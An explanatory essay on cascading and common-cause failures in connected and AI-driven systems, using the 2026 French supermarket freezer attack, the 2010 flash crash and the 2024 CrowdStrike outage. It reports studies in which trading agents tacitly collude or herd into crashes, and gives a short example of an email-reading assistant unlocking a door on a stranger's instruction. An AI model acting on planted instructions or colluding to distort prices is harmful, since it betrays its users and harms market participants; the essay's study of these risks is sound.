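# Unforeseen failures when AI spreads from separate applications to an Internet of Everything

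## From separate AI applications to connected ones

The Internet of Everything links devices, data, people and organisational processes in one network, with artificial intelligence (AI) making a growing share of the decisions. Engineers built most earlier AI systems for a single domain, such as road traffic or banking, with its own operators, rules and tests, and a mistake in one domain usually stayed there. When systems are connected, a failure in one, whether or not it involves AI, can cause harm in another, where nobody had checked for it in hazard analysis or tests.

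The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 did not need AI. On the night of Sunday 11 October, someone took remote control of refrigeration equipment in hundreds of shops and made it heat. The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* (2026) reported a temperature of 50 °C for six hours at about 150 stores of one chain, Intermarché. The retailers gave higher figures in Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), with at least 300 shops affected at Intermarché and its sister brand Netto, and over 100 at Coopérative U. Paris prosecutors confirmed food losses and fires. Intermarché's chief executive put the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide in one day.

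Entrevue's *Cyberattack on Intermarché, Leclerc and Super U* explained that commercial freezers periodically melt the frost on their heat exchangers for a limited time, often with heating elements. The attackers reportedly made this defrosting run continuously and raised the target temperature from the usual −18 °C to 50 °C. At the Intermarché in Gradignan, in south-western France, the heat in the cold room then set off the sprinklers. The store's manager thought the attack had begun at about eleven at night, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. A delivery driver found the stock room under water at four in the morning.

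Much of the affected equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, though Volný's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* reported that investigators were also examining Copeland and Dixell equipment. Shops commonly control their refrigerated aisles through panels that maintenance firms can access over the internet. According to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*, the authorities had not identified the attackers or how they got in, so it is unknown whether an AI system helped them. The attack did not require one, because anyone with access to a panel could change a setting, and that was enough to start a fire.

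### Where the phrase comes from

Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, adopted the phrase "Internet of Everything" in November 2012. Cisco's *Entering a New Era* (2012), a blog post from the end of that month, dated the older term, "Internet of Things", to 1999. Cisco's *The Internet of Everything Global Private Sector Economic Analysis* (2013) acknowledged that analysts had already been using the newer term for a couple of years. The same document forecast $14.4 trillion of profit "at stake" over ten years, and Cisco, as a seller of networks, had a commercial interest in how the term was defined.

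Dave Evans, then Cisco's chief futurist, wrote in *The Internet of Everything* (2012) that the Internet of Everything brings together people, process, data and things. The Internet of Things covers mainly the things, physical objects with sensors and software that exchange data over a network. A freezer that reports its temperature is part of the Internet of Things. If the same reading also triggers a technician's visit, a correction to the stock record and a change to a delivery route, the network includes people and procedures too. The survey *Internet of Everything in the 6G Era* (2026) still treats the Internet of Everything as more than a larger Internet of Things.

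AI lets a network make decisions as well as pass on data. In Evans's account, connected things would refine their raw data and send it to machines, computers and people for evaluation. Eight years later, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for Internet of Everything* (2020) described a network that could analyse data from millions of devices and then make "intelligent proactive decisions" itself. This difference matters most when the data are wrong. Somebody may doubt a faulty sensor's reading if the sensor only reports it, but if a system acts on the reading, the error leads to a shut valve or a cancelled order, which other systems then take as input.

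Evans mentioned "new risks" beside the opportunities but gave them little room. In its 2013 document, Cisco expected the network to protect connected devices, so that nobody would have to secure each one separately. Under that plan, an old controller should have been acceptable. Danfoss told the news agency AFP that most of the affected equipment in France was too old to receive security updates, and any protection from the surrounding network failed to keep the attackers out.

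### What separation used to do

Separation between systems contained failures, although people rarely chose it for that purpose. Different operators ran different systems, so a bad decision at a bank did not bind the electricity company. Information moved slowly, by posted form or overnight file, which left hours to catch a mistake. People also carried information between systems, and a clerk who retyped an order for 5,000 crates might ask whether the customer meant 50. Firms ran different software, so a bug in one firm's program did not exist in the next firm's.

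Refrigeration once had most of these barriers. With mechanical thermostats, overheating the refrigerators in 300 shops would have taken 300 visits. By 2026 the shops still had different operators, but this did not protect them. Intermarché, E.Leclerc and Coopérative U are competitors with separate organisations and computer systems, as Entrevue noted, but they may buy their refrigeration controls from the same maker and so share the same weakness.

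Keeping systems separate also has drawbacks. Retailers connected their freezers so that technicians could correct faults without driving to the shop, and so that a freezer could raise an alarm before the food spoiled. Connection probably prevents many small failures, but it also creates the chance that hundreds of sites will fail on the same night. This is worse than the same number of breakdowns spread over a year, because there are only so many technicians. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told ITPro that technicians would have to inspect and restore the systems site by site, even though the attack had not required anyone to visit the sites.

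### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to this kind of failure. The first, tight coupling, means that the links between parts are so direct and fast that a fault in one part reaches another before anyone can step in. The second, interactive complexity, means that the parts affect each other in ways the system's operators do not expect or cannot see.

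An ordinary plane journey can have both tight coupling and hidden dependencies. A traveller with twenty-five minutes to change planes has a tightly coupled trip: if the first flight lands forty minutes late, she misses the second, and she can do nothing on board to prevent it. With a four-hour wait, she would hardly notice the delay. Suppose instead that she skips her outbound flight, takes a train, and comes to the airport a week later to fly home. The airline has cancelled her return seat because its booking system voids the rest of a ticket when a passenger misses the first flight. A longer wait between planes would not have helped, because she did not know that one flight depended on the other and so had no reason to check.

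Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody planned for, and that such accidents are therefore "normal" (other researchers dispute how far this holds). The flood at Gradignan owed more to complexity than to speed. Roughly five hours passed before anyone noticed, enough time to cut the power. But the damage spread from a freezer setting to the fire sprinklers through hot air, a connection few people would list. After failing to find a new refrigerator without Wi-Fi, Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, "Buying more complexity, that means you're buying more vulnerability."

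### Four ways in which connection creates failures

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. The freezer heated the room, the heat opened the sprinklers, and the water ruined the stock room. Stopping any failure in the sequence prevents the ones after it. A simple timer in the freezer that ended every defrost after an hour, regardless of the controller's commands, might have prevented the water damage.

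In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a supplier, a model, an update or a condition, and none of them causes another to fail. When Carrefour's and Intermarché's freezers warmed up, for example, the failures at Carrefour did not cause those at Intermarché. The French article *Les congélateurs des supermarchés à travers l'Europe ont été touchés* reports that in a later wave of incidents elsewhere in Europe, the Irish chain SuperValu had trouble in 13 of its 223 stores and traced it to one model of refrigeration system. Using a variety of systems would have helped these shops, whereas cutting the links between them would not. A chain that buys from three makers is less likely to lose all its refrigeration at once, though it has to pay for three sets of spare parts and training.

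Feedback loops arise when automated systems react to each other's output, so that a small disturbance grows. For example, two online sellers of the same book might both use pricing programs. One program sets its price at 1.25 times the rival's, perhaps because the seller has better reviews, and the other undercuts slightly, at 0.99 times. Each full round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds the book costs more than eight times what it did. If the product of the two multipliers were below 1, the price would fall instead. Each rule looks sensible and would pass a test against a fixed price, but the outcome depends on the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller can see.

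The remaining way is for an instruction or a permission to cross from one domain into another, where it has effects that nobody had in mind. Permission to adjust a defrost cycle is minor in refrigeration, but it was also the power to set a shop on fire, and probably nobody considered that when granting it. AI creates more ways for this to happen. An AI assistant that both reads email and controls a front door lock could unlock the door because a stranger's email asked it to, which an ordinary mail program has no means of doing.

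### Why tests of single systems miss them

Suppose that a city, a hospital or a large company runs 20 connected systems and tests each one thoroughly, which takes 20 tests. These tests can miss failures that occur only when two or three systems interact. A set of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 20 systems have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At one test a day, testing the single systems takes under three weeks, and testing the triples takes more than three years. Suppliers will update the software during that time, and each update to one system means retesting the 19 pairs and 171 triples that include it.

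The numbers of pairs and triples also grow faster than the number of systems. Doubling the systems from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the pairs, to 780, and multiplies the triples by almost nine, to 9,880. Evans used similar arithmetic to argue for the benefits of connection, citing Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users. The number of pairs grows in nearly the same way, so anyone who expects more value from each new connection because of this law should also expect more places where two systems can disagree.

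Most of the 190 pairs never affect each other. The payroll program and the lifts, for example, need no joint test, and a good map of the connections may cut the work to a few dozen tests. Such maps are worth making, but they have to be correct, and the links that matter here are easy to leave out. A network diagram of the Gradignan store would probably not have shown a line from the freezers to the sprinklers. A diagram of French retail would not have joined Intermarché to Carrefour either, because the two chains had only similar equipment in common. The figure of 190 also counts each system in only one condition. If each can be working normally, overloaded, faulty or halfway through an update, every pair has 16 combinations and the 190 tests become 3,040.

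### Early warnings

Researchers had described the general danger some years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything*, a collection edited by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), considered what may happen when connected things "begin to reason, communicate and act autonomously". In one chapter, *Raising Them Right*, Alec Shuldiner of the design software company Autodesk argued that AI systems tend to become more capable by becoming larger and more complex, and that people already find many of them hard to comprehend. Anyone who wants really useful AI may therefore have to give up a detailed understanding of how some of it works. Because a really useful Internet of Everything needs really useful AI, the same trade-off applies to intelligent infrastructure, which Shuldiner named the "Internet of Big Things". He described the result as "a global operating system".

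The weak step in Shuldiner's argument is the move from infrastructure to opaque AI. Plenty of infrastructure runs on simple controllers that a technician can understand completely, and operators could choose to keep it that way. The argument applies only where they want abilities that simple controllers lack.

In *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), Galaz, Centeno and colleagues studied farming, forestry and fisheries, where AI was arriving together with sensors and robots. They defined systemic risks as risks that grow out of interactions among people, machines and the environment and can spread by contagion, and they traced the danger to "an increased connectivity between humans, machines and social-ecological systems". Borrowing from Perrow, they argued that even if people manage every component properly, say in a regional network of connected farms, problems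 can still spread through the connections and grow. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), kept cascading failures and external disruptions among its four kinds of risk.

The two warnings call for different remedies. If opacity is the main problem, research that explains how AI models work would remove much of it. But if Galaz and colleagues are right, a network could still fail even when each of its parts is perfectly understood. The French freezers fit their account better, although a deliberate attack is not an accident among well-managed parts. Galaz and colleagues did list targeted attacks as well.

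Neither work offered much evidence on how often such failures occur. Shuldiner made a conceptual argument. Galaz and colleagues combined a literature review with data on where companies were investing, which can show that the technology is spreading but not that it is causing cascades. Four years later, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) made a similar case for environmental harm in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, tracing it chiefly to AI's integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure. They drew on a literature review and six interviews, and said that quantifying these risks remained uncertain. Together, the three works give good reason to look for connected failures but little help in deciding where to look first.

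### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A failure is unforeseen if the hazard analysis and tests before deployment did not cover it. It is unforeseeable only if nobody could have predicted it from what people knew at the time. Unforeseen failures are often foreseeable, and the French attack is a clear example.

Coopérative U's chief executive called the attack "unprecedented", but two months earlier, on 9 August, the security company Claroty had published research on flaws in a Danfoss controller, the AK-SM 800A, that could let an attacker bypass the login and run code. According to ITPro, Claroty warned that such an attacker could "silently spoil the contents". Danfoss released a fix that apparently did not cover older, unsupported versions. In late August, refrigerators failed at about a dozen US military commissaries, and The Korea Times likened the food losses to those in France. Investigators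 have not confirmed that the French attackers used the flaws Claroty had found, but Claroty had warned of the same type of harm to the same type of device.

This judgement is too easy in hindsight, because after almost any disaster someone can find an old document that mentions the possibility. A fairer test is whether the warning was specific enough to act on. Claroty's warning was, because a shop owner who read it could have checked the model number and taken the controller off the internet. The same owner would have found no particular action to take in the warning from Galaz and colleagues.

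Foreseeable and unforeseeable failures need different remedies. Preventing a foreseeable failure requires someone whose job is to read the warnings and who has the money and authority to act on them. Operators can only limit the damage from an unforeseeable failure in advance, by building in slack between systems, constraints that software cannot override, and a way to disconnect quickly. People who describe a foreseeable failure as unforeseeable tend to skip the first remedy, which is cheaper.

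Publicizing a fix does not guarantee that anyone will apply it. After the French attack, freezers heated up overnight in shops in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg and Sweden, in some cases to the same 50 °C. John Billow, the head of Sweden's national cyber security centre, said that in the preceding weeks his centre had found many exposed industrial devices in the country and had clearly said that they needed updating.

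## The 2010 flash crash and automated trading

Stock exchanges linked large numbers of automated systems long before supermarkets connected their freezers to the internet. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within 36 minutes. The program that sold most heavily followed a fixed rule and did not learn from experience. The crash therefore shows how connected programs can fail without AI, and it provides a baseline for judging what AI adds to such failures.

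### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

The standard chronology comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All times are in New York time.

Investors were already nervous before the crash. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index of large US companies had fallen 161 points, about 1.5%, by 2:00 p.m. She mentioned worries about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming US jobs report.

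At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company owned shares, and if the market fell, its gain on the futures would offset some of its loss on the shares. It used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

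At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly all day and seldom hold much for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures while selling shares, or units of a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

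By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders had bought about as much as they were willing to hold and were now selling too, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. At 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

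Shares took longer to recover than the futures. According to preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), the S&P 500 was down 4.35% on the day at 2:40 and 8.58% between 2:45 and 2:47. A fund that was supposed to track the index fell 10.12%, a sign that the link between the two was failing. Even after the futures had turned, sell orders for many individual shares found almost no buyers, and falling prices triggered more sales because small investors had left standing orders to sell below a certain price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. A few trades went through at absurdly high prices, including one at $100,000 a share in the auction house Sotheby's. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were almost back to their levels before the drop.

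### How the selling fed on itself

The selling program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This is usually reasonable, since heavy trading tends to mean many buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from the same contracts moving between high-frequency traders who did not want to keep them.

Suppose the program sells a contract to one fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third. One sale has produced three trades. In the next minute the program sells 9% of a larger total, so it sells more contracts, and the fast traders have more to trade among themselves. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the regulators published their findings, summarized those findings as this loop.

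This example uses invented numbers to show when such a loop grows without limit. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands *c* times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *c* × *S*) in the next. It starts by selling 900, which is 9% of 10,000.

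| Minute | Sales if each contract changes hands 4 times | Sales if each contract changes hands 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,224 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 1,341 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 1,383 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 1,398 | 10,619 |

With four changes of hands, the sales level off at about 1,400 a minute. With sixteen, the program is selling almost twelve times as much in the fifth minute as in the first, although the other investors behave the same way. Sales keep growing instead of levelling off once 0.09 × *c* exceeds 1, which takes just over eleven changes of hands. The two booksellers' prices kept rising for the same reason.

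A fund company that tested its program by replaying an ordinary day's trades would have missed this, because recorded trades do not respond to new orders. It could still easily have stopped the program from selling faster as trading volume rose by setting a lowest acceptable price or a minimum time for completing the sale.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' account begins with the fund's sale in a market where buyers were already scarce. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) read the findings as showing that "there was no one culprit". But the fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price rose anyway. The size of the sale therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the regulators' account must also explain why buyers left and then returned.

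People also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. The market-data company Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers, which would mean it sold fairly passively, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, looks at the buyers' side. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts, and picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Over the three days before the crash, these 16 made about 34% of all trades by volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. With the slower market makers included, the total never passed 6,000. In the minutes before the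 crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was too many for these intermediaries to hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast accounts' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This does not clear the fast accounts of blame, since a falling market may make an otherwise harmless pattern very harmful. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price dropped further. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract of the published version omits that sentence. The study is also not fully independent of the official account of the crash, because the regulators drew on an early draft of it.

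The data also left out orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, which became important later. In April 2015 police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London and made money by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of his programs typically placed five large sell orders a little above the best price on offer. Whenever the market moved, it shifted them, usually within half a second, so that nobody would accept them. Other traders saw these orders and lowered their prices. On 6 May 2010 he switched this program on about 14 times, and while it ran, his orders made up on average more than 20% of all visible sell orders.

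The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported the authorities' claim that Sarao's orders helped start the crash, but in its own words said only that they "may have contributed". Sarao did not admit to causing the crash. He ran the same program more than 3,600 times, including on 4 and 5 May, with no other comparable collapse. The spoofing may well have made a fragile market worse, but it cannot explain why the market crashed that afternoon.

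These accounts are compatible. False orders could have put buyers off while the fund's sale used up demand from those who remained, and the high-frequency traders then sped up the fall. Nobody has settled how much each factor contributed. Placing such false orders, known as spoofing, is now banned under US law, but the ban would address only one of these factors.

### Traders that learn to hold back

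Anyone who read the selling program's rule could have seen that it ignored price. A learning program derives its rule from the results of earlier trades, so there is no written rule to inspect. When several learning programs trade in the same market, their interactions may produce behaviour that nobody chose.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in simulation. They replaced the few investors with private information in a model market with programs that learn by trial and error. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, identified the method as Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action in each situation. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

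*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) places language models in a similar market. In each period, two informed traders learn what the asset is worth and place orders, while some uninformed traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price from it. The informed traders never see each other's orders, and their only instruction is to maximise their own profit. Each may write itself a note of up to 60 words for the next period.

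Informed traders can earn more if they all buy less, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an asset is worth $12, its price starts at zero, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. Two informed traders who compete will buy 4 units each, which raises the price to $8 and gives each a profit of 4 × $4 = $16. If both buy only 3, the price stops at $6 and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. Their extra profit leaves the price further from the asset's true value, which harms everyone who relies on prices for information. A trader who cheats by buying 4.5 units while the other buys 3 makes $20.25 in that round.

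Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs kept to the profitable arrangement. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which a program trades cautiously until the price moves more than it should, then trades aggressively for a while in retaliation. In the example, cheating gains $2.25 once and each round of retaliation costs the cheat $2, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. Random orders from other traders make cheating harder to detect, which limits where the strategy can work.

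The other way, which the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls "artificial stupidity", involves no threat. If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, a program may rate such trades poorly and stop trying them. Programs that learn in the same way make the same mistake, and all become too cautious. According to the review, this persists even in efficient markets. It also seems harder to prevent, since a regulator looking for retaliation would find none.

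The financial writer Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025). He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants and asked how there could be secret agreements without agreements. He has a point about law and blame, where agreement and intent often matter, but the prices are just as wrong whatever the behavior is called.

It is less clear whether real markets would behave like this. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern among simulated power companies that used learning programs to set their bids, especially when the network was at its limits. But the study first selected the markets most prone to collusion, and it describes its results as an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), learning programs that quoted prices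 to buyers and sellers competed, and one of them captured a dominant share of the market. The outcome appears to depend a good deal on the details of the design. The 2026 review describes simulated auctions in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, though the tendency varied between models.

### Traders that sell together

Herding, where many traders do the same thing at once, makes prices move too much, while collusion makes them move too little. The 2010 crash was closer to herding. Language models could make herding more common because many customers may use the same model. Reliance on shared models also causes problems well beyond finance.

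*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated markets with hundreds of language-model traders and found a sharp threshold for crashes. In a market that could absorb five times as much selling as the basic version, 1,000 traders caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, while 1,500 caused one in every run. Tests with one trader, or a few hundred, would have shown nothing wrong.

The obvious remedies changed how many traders it took to crash the market but did not prevent crashes. When each trader acted at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 traders crashed the basic market in 13% of runs, and 600 did so in 97%. Giving the traders five different investor personalities made them less alike but did not prevent the crash. Using different models helped somewhat more. When a crash had begun elsewhere, a mixed group deepened it less than traders running only on the DeepSeek model did,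 because a third of the mixed group used a model that did not sell in response to price.

1,500 traders would be about 1% of the accounts with AI trading agents that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 trade the same share on the decisions of one model. That is a large assumption, though it might be closer to true for a popular share and a popular model.

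Bubbles can also form without any outside shock. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded an asset over 20 rounds, and trading tended to be heaviest around the price peak. Heavy trading thus tended to accompany the mispricing it would ideally correct, which is another reason not to treat high volume as a sign of a healthy market.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time during market stress. It added that a model might learn that such stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. Both bodies were describing possible dangers and had no AI-driven crash to study.

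### Whether circuit breakers are enough

Markets already have a defence in circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large or sudden price move. The five-second pause of 2010 is good evidence that even a very short halt can help. It was set to trigger when the next trades would have moved the E-mini more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, so fast traders could not add to the volume by passing contracts around. An auction then used the waiting orders to set a new starting price. The price stabilised straight afterwards, though a single case cannot prove that the pause was the reason.

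Later trading pauses give weaker evidence. Hartle (2023), in *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*, describes one from 13 December 2022, when unexpectedly low US inflation figures sent Nasdaq-100 share index futures sharply upwards. An automatic rule suspended trading, leaving one minute of the price chart blank. Nothing bad followed, but prices were rising on good news, and the rally might have ended just as well without a pause.

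In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The markets were orderly enough to reopen each time, but on some of those days prices kept falling. A halt can interrupt a feedback loop, but prices may still fall in response to bad news. A badly designed halt can even start a feedback loop. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

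A pause also protects only the market it covers. In 2010 the futures recovered after trading in them paused, while hundreds of shares and funds that had no such pause continued to fall. US exchanges have since added price bands for individual shares, which stop trades too far from the recent price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that these bands cannot replace controls inside the trading systems, because they respond to price alone. By the time a price has moved far enough to trigger one, the traders have already decided to sell. A circuit breaker offers no protection against the quiet collusion that Dou and colleagues found, because traders who hold back never move the price far enough to set it off.

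## The 2024 CrowdStrike failure and reliance on shared AI models

On 19 July 2024, roughly 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because each had received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. This was a common-cause failure, in which the computers had no effect on one another, unlike the trading programs that worsened the flash crash by reacting to each other. AI did not cause the CrowdStrike failure, though the company's software contains AI models. The case matters for AI because many organisations now depend on the same few language models, much as they depended on CrowdStrike.

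### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. The company releases a new version of the sensor every so often, with new code and AI models. Between releases, it sends out small files of settings, known as Rapid Response Content, that specify new patterns for the sensor to look for. The faulty file contained such settings, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as separate from the AI.

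The mistake dated from February 2024, when a new sensor version added a way to watch how programs on a Windows computer exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 values for the sensor to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months because every settings file accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July required a specific 21st value, which made the sensor read memory beyond the end of the 20-item list.

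An error like this in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where security software can monitor everything that happens on the machine and where an error stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, but in every one the staff had entered a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st value. The feature also passed a stress test in March, but the test's settings were designed to match any possible value, so the sensor never had to read the missing item. Before release, a checking program called the Content Validator passed the July file because CrowdStrike had built the program on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company also trusted the file because four earlier ones for the same feature had worked.

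The definition and the validator were consistent with each other but not with the sensor. CrowdStrike apparently never ran the new file on a working sensor before releasing it. Testing it on a single computer would probably have caused a crash and revealed the fault.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages to avoid sending a bad update to everyone. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), each version went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and only then to all customers, who could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content skipped these stages because it was meant to respond quickly to new attacks. An airline that chose to run an older sensor could therefore still receive the newest content within minutes.

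CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages too.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could restart and crash again before it had time to download the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable, because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi and gave the computer a better chance of downloading the fix in time. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine individually, for instance with a prepared USB drive, and might also need the recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Technicians could repair a cloud server by detaching its disk, attaching it to a healthy server, deleting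 the faulty file and moving the disk back.

The chief executive of Delta Air Lines said the company had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to RTTNews' *Delta Air Reportedly Expects CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $500 Mln* (2024). If each reset took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the work would take 10,000 hours, or more than four days for 100 technicians working around the clock. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. The French supermarkets faced the same site-by-site repairs two years later.

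### Airlines, hospitals and banks

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft said the effects were so large because the organisations that use CrowdStrike run many critical services. Market share is therefore a poor guide to dependence, since a product that almost no homes use can still run on most of an airport's check-in desks.

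Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its filing to the US securities regulator, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), put the cost at $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta was seeking damages from both CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had no reason to keep the total low. *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that its competitors United and American recovered sooner. The faulty file stopped Delta's computers, but something in Delta's own operations must have helped to prolong the disruption. A likely candidate is the system that matches crews to planes, which the outage also disrupted. An airline that has lost track of its crews cannot fly normally even after every computer has restarted. If so, the common-cause failure also started a cascade inside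 the company.

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent surgery, procedures and appointments, according to Advisory Board (2024). Other hospitals stayed open with some systems down. Researchers later estimated how many hospitals were affected by checking, from outside, which internet-connected systems had stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reported signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted services, including 239 for patients or for staff who needed patient data. Many came back within six hours, but 43 were out for more than 48 hours.

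CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that the unresponsive systems ran Windows, used CrowdStrike or were actually down. This is a fair objection to the exact count but a weaker one to the general finding, since many hospital groups had confirmed interruptions at the time.

Banks seem to have fared better, at least in Britain. *CrowdStrike outage*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found "minimal consumer harm" among the firms the FCA regulates. It also found that some affected firms provided services to other financial firms, which spread the disruption. A bank with no CrowdStrike software could therefore lose a service, and it might not know why unless it had mapped its suppliers and their suppliers. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024) reported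 estimated losses of $1.15 billion in banking and $1.94 billion in health care. The banking figure is compatible with the FCA's finding because the FCA looked only at Britain, and a bank can spend heavily on repairs without any customer missing a payment.

### How a shared cause defeats backups

Organisations usually guard against failure by keeping backups. Suppose a hospital has three separate ways to look up a patient's medicines, and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about half a minute a year.

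Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as the same security software. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and disables all three at once. The remaining failures are independent and add less than one in a million to that probability. The hospital therefore has none of the three systems for almost nine hours a year, instead of half a minute.

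Each system is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the added risk. Adding a fourth system would not help much either. If failures were independent, it would reduce the risk of all the systems failing together from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but the shared cause would disable the fourth system too, so the risk would stay at about one in a thousand. Running one of the three on different software would help the hospital more. Even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, all three would fail together about a hundred times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

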